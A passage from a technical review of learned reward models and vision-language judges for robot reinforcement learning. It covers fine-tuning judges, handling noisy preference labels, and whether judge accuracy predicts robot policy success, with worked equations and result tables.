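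The simulator rendered each candidate's outcome in these tests, so errors in the video model can't explain that fall. One possible cause is the shortage of failures, with only 28 in the sink task's 250 rollouts. Another is the choice of five very different candidates. When a policy succeeds almost 90% of the time, its usual action is probably good, and selecting for variety may leave that action out.

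The simulated gain may also be somewhat inflated. The policy's success rates without the judge exactly match the counts in the judge's data (193 of 250 rollouts for closing a fridge, or 77.2%), so both evidently come from the same rollouts. If the guided policy also started from the positions used in those rollouts, the judge had an advantage it would not have in a new kitchen.

On the real arm, people produced the failures by steering the robot. These acted failures seem to be good enough, which helps anyone without a working policy. But no policy produced them, so the real-arm results don't show whether a policy's own failures would train the judge better.

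The video model needs more data and computation than the judge. For the bowl task, it needed recordings of random movement with about four times as many time steps as the judge's recordings. Predicting five outcomes took about 25 seconds on eight A100 GPUs, and comparing them took one more second. The robot then moved for less than two seconds before the next decision. The video model also sometimes showed the gripper holding a brick that it would miss in reality, and no judge can correct for that. Even a perfect judge would be of limited help, because it can only pick from what the policy proposes. In a separate test, always picking the best of five samples raised a policy's success rate from 31% to 48%.

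### The same recordings, two starting points

How much a judge gains from local data depends heavily on its earlier training. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both Robometer and the Qwen3-VL model it was built from on RoboFAC, a collection of 10,722 recordings from 16 tasks. The dataset is not tiny, and it is unusual because 88% of the recordings are failures. About 94% of the recordings come from simulators.

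| Model | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Success-minus-failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, no tuning | 0.652 | 0.436 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-VL, LoRA adapter | 0.701 | 0.067 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-VL, all weights | 0.727 | 0.102 | 0.008 |
| Robometer, LoRA adapter | 0.875 | 0.786 | 0.271 |
| Robometer, all weights | 0.884 | 0.802 | 0.302 |

Both models learned from the same recordings in the same way, so the large difference in tau comes from their starting points. The adapter run for Robometer used 4,000 training examples (500 steps with batches of eight). Robometer had already been trained on 416,000 examples in its general training, so it only needed adjusting. Qwen3-VL started with untrained output networks, which still had to learn how to turn its internal vectors into scores.

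The training target helps explain why Qwen3-VL's tau stayed so low. Its progress output is trained mostly on successes, where elapsed time predicts progress well. Failures without progress scores can improve that output only through what it shares with the preference output. Robometer's long training had already built that connection, but 4,000 examples were apparently too few to build it in Qwen3-VL.

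A plain model can do much better on narrower data. Liang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL with LoRA on 1,709 successes and 1,929 failures from a single simulator, and it reached a tau of 0.92 on other tasks from that simulator. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always need to start from a general robot judge, but doing so seems to matter more when the scenes are varied and the training is short.

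For Robometer, the adapter did nearly as well as full training and needed only one RTX A6000 GPU for about eight hours. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) cites a similar amount of compute as a drawback of tuning general judges for each task. It instead aims for a reward model that learns from a handful of demonstrations and handles new variants of a task without more training.

### Adapting from one demonstration

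Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, got the new data down to a single demonstration per task. Their judge first learned from about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. It receives pictures of the start and the goal, along with a "before" state $p$ and an "after" state $q$ from several cameras, and predicts how far the task has moved between them. If $\Phi$ is progress from 0 to 1, the correct answer, which the paper calls a hop, is

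$$H(p,q)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)} & \text{if the task moved forwards}\\[2ex]\dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{\Phi(p)} & \text{if it moved backwards}\end{cases}$$

If a drawer goes from half open to three-quarters open, it has covered half of the remaining distance, so the hop is 0.5. If it goes from half open to a quarter open, it has lost half of its progress and the hop is −0.5.

To adapt the judge, a person demonstrates the new task once. Each frame gets a progress value from its place in the demonstration, and the model trains to reduce the squared error of its predicted hops. One demonstration provides many training pairs because any two frames can be paired in either order. Fifty frames give 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, half of which show the task going backwards. However, these reversed pairs contain no real accidents, as with Robometer's rewound videos.

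On three real tasks, the policy averaged 85.0% success with the adapted judge and 63.2% with the unadapted one. Tan and colleagues found that without adaptation, the judge sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones in unfamiliar situations. The comparison strongly supports adapting even a judge with very broad training.

Only the judge used the single demonstration. The policy started from 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practised for about 150 rollouts, roughly an hour of robot time, while a person corrected unsafe actions. Across eight real tasks, it reached 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for a method using a sparse reward.

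### Overfitting and forgetting

A model fine-tuned on a small dataset can overfit, learning quirks of the training recordings that don't hold elsewhere. It can also forget, as the new training overwrites abilities it had before. *Adapt2Reward*, a 2024 conference paper by Yang, Chen and colleagues, warned that adapting video-language models with recordings from a few robot tasks in one environment risks both problems.

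They were especially concerned that a model trained on only a few examples with plain success and failure labels can learn to give high scores to successes that look like its training examples and low scores to everything else. It would then reject a robot that completed the task in a new way. To prevent this, they sorted the failed videos into clusters and learned a "failure prompt" for each cluster, a short set of trainable vectors that goes in front of the task description. The model has to match a failed video to a particular type of failure, so it can't treat everything unfamiliar as failed. They also trained on videos of people, which cover far more tasks and places than the robot recordings.

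Forgetting is still a problem with larger models and more data. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tuned a 27-billion-parameter judge on 52,598 episodes to decide whether a robot had succeeded. On a familiar type of robot, tuning raised the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) from 88.1% to 95.2%. But on 80 of the test episodes with this type of robot, which showed two tasks missing from the robot-specific training data, it rose only from 91.3% to 92.5%. In unfamiliar laboratories, tuning did not help. The AUROC was 0.900 before tuning and 0.890 after, a difference small enough to be chance.

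The result would probably have been worse without a safeguard in the loss. For an attempt with the correct answer $y$, let $q_0$ be the original model's probabilities for success and failure and $q$ the tuned model's. The loss is

$$L = w\,\text{CE}(y,q) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(q_0 \,\|\, q)$$

The first term, cross-entropy with a weight $w$, rewards correct answers. The second term penalises the tuned model for moving away from the original one. If the original model gives a successful attempt a 0.80 probability of success, the penalty is about 0.01 for raising that to 0.85 and 0.43 for raising it to 0.99. Chen set $\lambda$ to 1 and applied the penalty only to certain research datasets, so the model could change its answers on the others without penalty. A version without the penalty had an AUROC of 0.847 in the unfamiliar laboratories, although each version was trained only once.

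Training for too long on a few recordings makes both dangers worse. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 250 real rollouts, 50 for each of five types of task. Training ran for 200 steps with batches of 128, or about 100 passes through the data. Guo and colleagues checked 40 trajectories by hand and found that the judge's yes-or-no answers let through 8 of the 18 failures. They cut the false positives substantially by accepting an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This kind of threshold suits their method because it trains the policy on the accepted attempts, so losing some good ones is acceptable.

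### When the policy outgrows the data

The recordings for a judge come from whatever the policy can do at the time. A weak policy rarely succeeds and a strong one rarely fails, and either can leave too few contrasts to learn from. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and tries $n$ times from one starting position, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure to compare is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

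The chance that five tries include both a success and a failure is 94% for a policy that succeeds half the time. Sudhakar and colleagues' policy succeeded 7.2% of the time at closing a blender lid, which lowers the chance to 31%, and 88.8% of the time on the sink task, which lowers it to 45%. In practice, the chances are even lower because some positions are consistently easy or consistently hard.

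The type of failure also changes, so recordings of a weak policy may not prepare the judge for a better one, as the ROVED experiments also suggested. If the early policy usually missed the drawer's handle, the judge may have learned that touching the handle is a good sign. A later policy may always reach the handle but sometimes let it slip. The guided policy of Sudhakar and colleagues couldn't learn to exploit the judge's mistakes because its weights never changed.

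VLAW offers some evidence that a judge tuned on early rollouts can stay useful for a while as the policy improves. Guo and colleagues tuned the judge only on the first round of rollouts, when the policy succeeded 46.0% of the time, and kept using it in a second round, when the policy had reached 74.4%. The final policy succeeded 86.8% of the time. However, the judge only selected videos for the policy to imitate, and two rounds give a policy little opportunity to exploit the judge's errors.

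The obvious remedy is to label some new rollouts each time the policy improves and tune the judge again. Tan and colleagues added a check that needs no labels. Their judge can estimate progress by measuring forwards from the start, giving $\Phi_F$, or backwards from the goal, giving $\Phi_B$. They observed that the two estimates tend to agree in familiar scenes and diverge in unfamiliar ones, so they trust an estimate less when the two differ:

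$$w = \exp\left(-\alpha\left(\frac{|\Phi_B-\Phi_F|}{(\Phi_B+\Phi_F)/2}\right)^2\right)$$

With $\alpha = 20$, the value used in one simulated experiment, estimates of 0.50 and 0.60 give a weight of 0.52. Estimates of 0.40 and 0.80 give a weight of about 0.0001, so the program barely changes the previous progress value. The check can't catch an error that affects both estimates equally, such as mistaking the upper drawer for the middle one from either direction.

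### How few recordings are enough

One demonstration is the smallest amount that worked in these experiments, but only for a judge that had already learned from 3,400 hours of video. For a general model without that training, the smallest set was the 41 recordings of the bowl task. Fine-tuning on them more than doubled the overlap between the bowl and the mat. Sudhakar and colleagues did not vary the number of recordings, so their results don't show whether 20 would have been enough or 200 would have been much better.

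Anyone with a new task can find out how many attempts the judge needs by tuning it on 10, 20 and 40 attempts and testing each version on the same held-out attempts. The test set shouldn't be too small, because if a judge is right about 18 attempts out of 20, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

A strong model with no tuning is also worth testing. In Chen's comparison, GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% on the familiar robot and RoboJev reached 95.2%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-6 Astra received only four frames of each attempt, while RoboJev received at least ten. On the two tasks missing from RoboJev's robot-specific training, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and RoboJev 92.5%. Local data may therefore add little when the judge only has to decide whether an attempt succeeded. It probably adds more when the judge has to compare nearly identical images, although Sudhakar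 and colleagues' untuned baseline for that task was an older model, Gemini 3. A tuned open model can also be cheap to run. RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second per episode on one H100 GPU and costs roughly $0.19 per thousand judgements.

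## Learning a reward from labels that are still partly wrong

Even a judge tuned on the robot's own task gets some comparisons wrong. Researchers can design the rest of the training so that wrong labels do less damage, instead of improving the judge further. How well this works depends mainly on whether the errors are random.

Suppose the true probability of preferring a half-open drawer to a closed one is 0.95, and 20% of the labels flip at random. The half-open drawer then wins with probability

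$$0.95\times 0.8 + 0.05\times 0.2 = 0.77$$

The learned log-odds, which equal the gap between the two rewards, shrink from $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ to $\ln(0.77/0.23) = 1.21$. The half-open drawer still gets the higher reward. For a true probability $p$ and a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the general rule is

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\,(p-\tfrac12)$$

The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ also affects how many labels the learner needs. When 20% of labels are flipped, a majority vote of about 7 labels favours the half-open drawer 95% of the time. When 40% are flipped, reaching that same 95% takes about 80 labels.

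Now suppose 20% of the labels are again wrong, but all the errors fall on one kind of pair. One pair in five compares opening the correct drawer with opening the wrong one, and the judge reverses all of these labels. For those pairs, the probability that the label favors the correct drawer falls from 0.95 to 0.05, and the log-odds become −2.94. The judge is as accurate overall as before, but the reward model learns to give the wrong drawer a higher reward.

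### Filtering out wrong labels

ROVED's filter, which comes from RIME, treats a label as suspicious when the reward model gives it a low probability. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that depend on what the segments show. They used a script to label pairs of simulated movement segments correctly, then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels according to various rules. One rule flipped labels more often when the two segments were similar, and another flipped the labels of the pairs the reward model was least certain about.

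Some of these errors hurt RIME much more than random flips did, and in most settings preference learning with no filter did better than RIME. There were exceptions, such as a walking task in which RIME did slightly better with errors tied to large differences in joint torque than with random ones. But Li and colleagues found that language models' errors resembled those that depend on the segments' content.

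A likely reason for RIME's trouble is that its filter keeps a label, whether right or wrong, when the reward model scores the two segments about equally, and real judges make many of their mistakes on such close pairs.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) also selects labels with a low loss, but each reward model trains on labels selected by another. It uses three reward models that start from different random weights. The first selects the 60% of each batch on which its loss is lowest, and the second trains on those labels. The second selects labels for the third, and the third for the first. If a model that had learned a mistake selected its own labels, it would keep selecting ones that agree with the mistake, whereas another model may not share it.

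On a hammering task with 40% of labels randomly flipped, about 80% of the labels that this selection kept were correct. Out of 100 labels, 40 of them wrong, the method keeps 60, of which about 12 are wrong. It discards about 28 wrong labels and 12 correct ones.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations, which the policy imitates before reinforcement learning begins and keeps training on afterwards. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three Meta-World tasks tested. On the button-pressing task, PEBBLE failed completely, while TREND's three reward models reached about 40% success without a demonstration and about 90% with one. Adding the demonstration to PEBBLE prevented total failure but did not produce a good policy.

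Huang and colleagues then replaced the script with a real judge, Gemini-1.5-Flash, which got 36.4% of the labels wrong on a drawer-opening task. RL-VLM-F succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration, and TREND reached about 90%. TREND usually uses two demonstrations for this task, so the extra one may account for part of the difference. RL-VLM-F's original experiments were also easier, because the arm and the goal always started in the same place, while Huang and colleagues varied both.

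The same judge was wrong up to half the time on hammering and pressing a button. TREND struggled on both tasks with the judge's labels, although it succeeded on them with random flips. At an error rate of 50%, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is zero, so on average the labels contain no information for a filter to recover.

### Leaving out the hard pairs

Another option is to avoid collecting doubtful labels. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether the judge will give a preference for a pair or decline to answer. It then multiplies the probability of an answer by an estimate of how much the reward model would learn from the label. A pair with an estimated value of 0.6 and a 30% chance of an answer scores 0.18, while one with a value of 0.5 and a 90% chance scores 0.45, so the second goes to the judge.

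Using labels from a real judge, SPEAR averaged 88.9% success on six Meta-World tasks, 23.3 percentage points above the best earlier method that uses a vision-language model. Choosing easier pairs can't explain all of that gain, because SPEAR also starts training with a reward program that the model writes and changes RL-VLM-F's prompt, which had produced order bias and led the model to mix up details of the two options. Choosing easier pairs also doesn't remove confident mistakes, since a judge that always prefers the wrong drawer never declines to answer.

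### Regularising with the current policy

VARP, the method that draws the gripper's path on the final image, also adds a term to the reward model's loss. If $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss and $\pi$ the current policy, Singh and colleagues minimise

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, lowers the loss when the current policy's rollouts $\tau$ earn more learned reward. It is meant to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes. If a few wrong labels rank the policy's recent behaviour too low, this term pushes the learned reward for that behaviour back up.

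The sum contains the reward model's own output, not the true reward, so the term also raises the reward of a policy that opens the wrong drawer. It can help when the policy is already improving, but it contains no information about whether the policy is doing the right task.

In locomotion tasks, the regulariser increased returns by 20–30%. However, the labels in that experiment came from a script with access to the true reward, so the result doesn't show how well the regulariser handles a judge's errors. With GPT-4o as the judge, Singh and colleagues report that the regulariser and path sketches together increased episode reward by 27%. But they define episode reward as the sum of the learned rewards, which the regulariser raises directly, so success rate is a better measure there.

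### Using the labels only as a hint

VLM-PBRS, the method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, limits the harm that any label can do. It trains a preference model $\hat r$ on the judge's labels as RL-VLM-F does, but squeezes the output into a potential between 0 and 0.9:

$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\text{sigmoid}(\hat r(s))$$

The policy then learns from the sparse true reward $R$ plus a shaping term, the same kind that EPIC distance ignores:

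$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the judge wrongly favours a state where the gripper hovers beside the handle, so its potential is 0.8, while the states around it have 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving there earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.59. Staying there earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008 per step, and leaving earns about −0.6. If the same 0.8 were an ordinary reward, the robot could collect it at every step by staying there.

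Over a whole rollout of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

VLM-PBRS sets the potential of the final state to zero, so shaping adds only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return. The policy can't change the starting state, so this amount is the same for every policy and the best policy stays the best. This holds for any potential, including one learned from systematically wrong labels. Learning can still be slow, however, because a bad potential can send the robot exploring in the wrong direction for a long time.

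The tests used small, real vision-language models as judges. On four Meta-World tasks, Ovis2 was right on 47.7% to 59.4% of the pairs where it gave a preference. It chose the second image at least 80% of the time, but because the images were randomly ordered, this bias mostly became noise. Qwen3-VL-8B was more accurate in a simulated kitchen, at 60.4% to 75.3%.

Agents learned faster with VLM-PBRS than with the sparse reward alone on all seven tasks, although the gain was slight on the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than chance. On the button-pressing task, they also learned faster with VLM-PBRS than with the hand-written dense reward. RL-VLM-F, which also received the sparse reward in these tests, interfered with learning on the button task and two of the three kitchen tasks.

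A separate door-opening experiment flipped labels at random. Learning became faster once at least 60% of the labels were correct. Even with every label wrong, the worst possible systematic error, the policy eventually learned the task. But this protection against wrong labels depends entirely on the true success signal, which on a real robot requires a sensor or a reliable success detector.

### Scoring the change as well as the state

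A reward model's score for an old state can shift each time new labels arrive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, therefore train two models on the same labels. The absolute model scores the current image $s_t$, as in RL-VLM-F. The relative model compares it with the image from 16 steps earlier and outputs the probability that the first image it receives is better. The reward is the average of the two:

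$$R_t = 0.5\,R^{\text{abs}}(s_t) + 0.5\,R^{\text{rel}}(s_t,s_{t-16})$$

The relative part of the reward is 1 for progress, −1 for a setback and 0 when the answer is unclear. The program runs the small relative model on the two images in both orders and requires the answers to agree. For example, if the model gives the current image a probability of 0.70 when that image comes first, but gives the earlier image 0.65 when the order is swapped, it is favouring whichever image comes first, so the relative reward is 0. This check removes some order bias without extra queries to the judge. Removing it made the policies noticeably worse.

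Comparing states over time also makes cyclic tasks possible. If a robot has to keep moving clockwise around a ring, no fixed score for each position can reward progress all the way round, but a comparison of two positions can. However, the relative reward can be exploited in a way that shaping avoids, because every step of progress gets a reward of 1, no matter how small the step is. A robot that opened a drawer slowly and slammed it shut could receive 1 far more often than −1. The absolute part of the reward counteracts this by rewarding every step spent with the drawer open.

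All the labels for the main results came from a real judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was right on 84% to 87% of pairs in three Meta-World tasks. VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both succeeded 100% of the time on those tasks and on three other control tasks, and even CLIP similarity solved three of the six. VLM-AR3L did better than RL-VLM-F in the video game Minecraft, where it succeeded 95% of the time at milking a cow, compared with 50%, and 85% of the time at fighting a spider, compared with 53%. These figures come from the best checkpoints of three runs. The second score seems to help in long, visually varied tasks, but Chen and colleagues have not shown a benefit for robot arms.

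### Adding a learned correction to a written reward

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) adds two parts to form the reward. One is a short program, written by a language model, that uses measured quantities such as the distance from a hammer to a nail. The other is a residual, an image-based reward model trained on a judge's labels, which covers what the program misses. *CoRe* limits each part to between −0.5 and 0.5 so that neither can dominate the total.

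The labels also help to choose the program. At each update, the language model proposes four candidates, and CoRe keeps the one whose rewards agree with the most labels. Random errors hardly affect this choice, because the better program still agrees with more labels. If a random 20% of the labels are wrong, a program that orders 90% of pairs correctly agrees with 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them, and one that orders 70% correctly agrees with 62%. Checking agreement takes far less time than training a policy under each candidate. It can also catch some bad behaviour, such as hitting a nail with the hammer's handle, which a program chosen only for driving in the nail may teach the robot.

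The judge was again Gemini 2.0 Flash, this time comparing short clips of three frames. It gave no preference on 33.5% of pairs and was right on 77% of the rest. With 500 labels per task, CoRe averaged 99.0% success on seven Meta-World tasks, compared with 56.8% for RL-VLM-F with 5,000 labels and 99.3% for the benchmark's dense reward. The two parts did much worse separately:

| Reward | Pressing a button | Hammering | Inserting a peg |
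|---|---|---|---|
| Written program only | 59.3% | 54.0% | 88.0% |
| Learned residual only | 8.7% | 49.3% | 36.0% |
| CoRe | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |

CoRe also outperformed the other learned rewards on a real arm, succeeding in 90% of 20 attempts at opening a drawer and 80% at hammering. The policies had learned in a simulation built to match the real setup, so the judge never assessed real images. CoRe saves the engineer from writing the reward, but it needs the positions of objects and still relies on the simulator to measure success, because it chooses its first reward program by how well trained policies complete the task.

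### Training the policy without a reward model

PLARE removes the reward model altogether. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, argue that errors in a reward model spread to the network that estimates future rewards and then to the policy. PLARE instead makes the actions in the preferred segment more probable than those in the other. For each segment, it computes

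$$S = \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

and minimises

$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{S_{\text{better}}}}{e^{S_{\text{better}}}+e^{\lambda S_{\text{worse}}}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are fixed settings. Take segments of one step and set both to 1. If the policy gives the better action a probability of 0.3 and the worse one 0.2, the loss is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. Changing these to 0.4 and 0.1 lowers it to 0.22. A wrong label pushes the probabilities in the opposite direction, so PLARE still needs some protection. It drops ties and uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and makes individual labels harder to memorise.

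The policy learned from 2,500 stored attempts per task, about half of them successful, without acting in the simulator. Gemini labelled 10,000 pairs for each of four Meta-World tasks and got 20–30% wrong. PLARE's success rate averaged 70.0%, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F on the same labels and 51.9% for imitating the stored attempts. The advantage over RL-VLM-F may be partly due to tuning, because Luu and colleagues chose the dropout rate that gave the best result on each task. PLARE also had the highest success rate on two simple tasks with a real robot arm, but each method had only ten trials.

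### Correcting the labels or the judge

Most of these methods add a second source of information that the judge's errors can't corrupt:

| Method | Errors in the tests | Information besides the labels |
|---|---|---|
| TREND | Random flips on three tasks; a real judge worked on one of the three | One to three demonstrations |
| VARP's regulariser | None when tested alone | The current policy's behaviour |
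| VLM-PBRS | Real judges, and random flips on one task | A true success signal |
| VLM-AR3L | A real judge | None |
| CoRe | A real judge | Object positions and a measure of success |
| PLARE | A real judge | Stored attempts, half of them successful |

When this information is available, changing the learner can help as much as correcting the labels. On PLARE's four tasks, switching from RL-VLM-F to PLARE raised average success by 8.3 points. Replacing all of Gemini's labels with the true ones added another 8.3 points, bringing the average to 78.3%. Nearly all of the second gain came from two tasks, sweeping a puck into a hole (from 65.5% to 84.0%) and opening a door (from 70.9% to 85.0%). Correct labels brought no improvement on sliding a plate.

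CoRe's hammering task supports the same conclusion. Upgrading the judge from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash raised success with the residual alone from 49.3% to 62.6%, at six times the cost. Keeping the older judge and adding the written program raised it to about 97%. The comparison is uneven because the program uses exact positions, while the judge has only pictures. The choice of judge still matters within CoRe. Hammering success fell to 88.7% with Qwen3-VL-8B, and labels from Video-LLaVA-7B, an older open model, were too unreliable to use. Ni and colleagues did not test CoRe with a stronger judge on a task where CoRe had room to improve.

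For a new task, a person can check perhaps a hundred of the judge's labels and sort the mistakes by what the two options show. If the mistakes are scattered, filtering the labels or collecting more probably takes less work than retraining the judge. If they cluster on one distinction, such as which drawer the robot opened, a filter will probably miss them. In that case, the judge needs training examples of that distinction, or the policy needs a success signal from another source.

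## Whether better judgements produce better policies

ROVED, SAFT and Demo2Reward all produced better policies, but they mostly compared one new method with older ones. These comparisons do not show whether a judge's accuracy on recorded episodes predicts how well a robot will learn from it. To test this, researchers have to keep the robot, the task and the learning algorithm fixed, change only the judge, and count how often each resulting policy succeeds.

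Several of these experiments use a learning method called DSRL. It starts from a policy that has learned from demonstrations and produces actions by refining random noise in small steps. DSRL freezes this policy and trains a second network to choose the noise. A real robot can improve this way in under an hour, but mainly by choosing among actions the original policy could already produce.

### Accuracy and success in simulation

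RoboReward first tests which kind of score from a judge works best as a reward, using three simulated RoboMimic tasks. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to score whole episodes in three ways: as a success or failure, as progress on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and as progress in five levels. They then used each kind of score as the reward for DSRL, with three random seeds. Policies trained on either progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own success signal, but those trained on the judge's success-or-failure scores did much worse.

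The simulator's signal was also either success or failure, so a binary reward works well when it is correct. Mistakes probably harm a binary reward more than a progress score, because each one shifts the reward across its whole range, while an error of one level on a five-level progress score shifts it by a quarter of the range.

The researchers then tested whether more accurate judges produce better policies. They took the untuned model and copies of the five-level judge saved at different stages of its training, measured each one's mean absolute error on held-out simulated episodes, and trained policies with each. Judge accuracy correlated strongly with policy success (0.83), accounting for about 69% of the variation in success ($0.83^2$).

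However, nearly all of these judges are the same model at different points in training. As a model trains, it usually makes fewer mistakes of every kind, so the correlation can't show which mistakes matter to the policy. Nor can it show whether a fully trained judge that sometimes rewards the wrong object is better than one that sometimes misses a success. The untuned model may also account for much of the correlation if it was far less accurate than the rest. The test episodes came from the same simulator as the training episodes, so the result is weak evidence of how well a general benchmark predicts success on a new robot.

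### Two judges and a person on a real arm

Lee and colleagues next trained policies on a real WidowX arm. The tasks were to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and to pull open a drawer. The reward came at the end of each episode, from RoboReward 8B, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 or a person. Each policy trained for 6,000 steps, which is at least 86 episodes, and then had 20 test trials. The table gives the success rates, with 95% intervals calculated by Wilson's method:

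| Source of the reward | Moving the monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% (1–24%) | 10% (3–30%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% (3–30%) | 45% (26–66%) |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% (30–70%) | 80% (58–92%) |
| Person | 75% (53–89%) | 90% (70–97%) |

RoboReward's lead over Gemini is fairly secure on the monkey task, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 to 61 percentage points. On the drawer task the interval runs from 5 to 58 points, so the lead is probably real but could be small. The person's lead over RoboReward could be due to chance on either task. Even with the tasks combined, the person's 33 successes out of 40 are not clearly better than RoboReward's 26.

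These intervals cover only chance variation in the test trials. The paper gives one result for each reward and task, and a second training run with the same judge might give a different result. The person also scored only 1 or 0, while the judges scored from 1 to 5, so comparing them does not test accuracy alone.

The ranking matches the two judges' order on RoboRewardBench, but with only two judges, the orders had an even chance of matching by luck. The researchers did not train a policy with GPT-5 mini, which would have been an informative third judge. It had the lowest error of all 22 models on the benchmark's Bridge recordings, which come from the same collection as this policy's training data.

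One of Gemini's mistakes may explain why the policy barely improved on the monkey task. Gemini gave the full score of 5 to an episode that ended with the gripper still holding the monkey above the towel, and its description of the video included a placement that the video did not clearly show. If holding the monkey above the towel gets the full score, releasing it cannot increase the policy's reward.

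### Robometer against RoboReward

Liang and colleagues tested the versions of Robometer described earlier by using them to train policies from scratch on two tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. One task was to close a drawer and the other was to close a microwave. The Robometer versions had been trained on other LIBERO tasks. Over five seeds, policies learned fastest from the version trained with both comparisons and failed attempts. They needed a quarter to a half as many steps as policies trained with the sparse reward.

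This is a cleaner test than comparing two unrelated judges. But the best version was also ahead on value-order correlation, Kendall's tau and the success-minus-failure gap, so the experiment does not show which of these measures matters most. The researchers also chose tasks that a policy trained with the sparse reward eventually solves almost every time, so the results show how fast the policy learns rather than how good it becomes.

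On real robots, they compared Robometer with RoboReward 4B, the stronger of the two RoboReward models in their ranking test. Two experiments used DSRL to improve π0, a general-purpose robot policy, over 10,000 steps. In one, the robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. In the other, it had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. π0 succeeded 20% of the time on both before training. Two further experiments trained policies on a fixed set of good and bad recordings, without letting the robot practise. The best alternative in the table is RoboReward for the first two tasks, and whichever of RoboReward and the sparse reward did better for the others:

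| Task | Robometer | Best alternative | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto the table | 85% | 55% | 30 (2 to 53) |
| Corn in the pot, then the lid | 70% | 20% | 50 (19 to 70) |
| Bread into the oven, stored data | 85% | 55% | 30 (2 to 53) |
| Bowl onto a plate, stored data | 15% | 5% | 10 (−11 to 31) |

Only the two-stage result is well supported. The difference between 17 and 11 successes out of 20 is borderline. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would have an 8% chance of occurring under Fisher's exact test, which is a stricter test. The plate result compares three successes with one, which is too few to show a difference.

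The paper summarises the first two rows as a 2.5-fold advantage, which is an average of two ratios:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{85}{55}+\frac{70}{20}\right) = \frac{1.55+3.5}{2} \approx 2.5$$

This average gives a lot of weight to the task where RoboReward did badly. If RoboReward had succeeded in five of the 20 two-stage trials instead of four, the average would have been about 2.2, and with three successes, 3.1. Dividing the summed success rates gives 155/75, or about 2.1. The differences of 30 and 50 percentage points are easier to interpret.

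Robometer had a clearer advantage at choosing training data. Liang and colleagues used several methods to pick 100 short clips for each task from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot, then trained a policy to imitate each selection. The policies trained on Robometer's selections succeeded 65% of the time at stirring a pot and 70% at opening a drawer, while those trained on other selections succeeded at most 15% of the time. The other methods also found mostly relevant clips, but the researchers say these included more failed and clumsy attempts. A judge that recognises the right task can therefore still select poor training data if it does not recognise when the robot does the task badly.

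### What a false success does to learning

In the bowl experiment, the judge's output determined both the reward and when the task counted as finished, so a false positive ended the episode and recorded a failure as a success. Liang and colleagues found that 45 of RoboReward's 51 success verdicts during training were wrong, often because the robot had picked up something other than the bowl. All 18 of Robometer's success verdicts were right.

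The reward formula made these mistakes costly. Each step earned −1 plus the judge's score between 0 and 1, and the step that ended the episode as a success earned only the score. Suppose the score is 0.5 until the judge declares success and 1 at that moment. If the robot really finishes the task at step 120, its total reward without discounting is

$$119\times(-0.5)+1 = -58.5$$

If it picks up the wrong object at step 60 and the judge calls that a success, the total is

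$$59\times(-0.5)+1 = -28.5$$

The wrong action earns more because it stops the penalties sooner. The episode also ends before the robot can practice what should have come next. Surprisingly, the policy trained with RoboReward still rose from 20% to 55%. Perhaps many of the movements that earned false rewards also helped with the real task.

False successes did more harm in the two-stage task. π0 often dropped the corn near the pot instead of in it, and RoboReward often gave these attempts the top score, which moved the robot on to the second stage, the lid. The penalty per step was smaller in that stage, so the policy was penalised less if it got there early. After training, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

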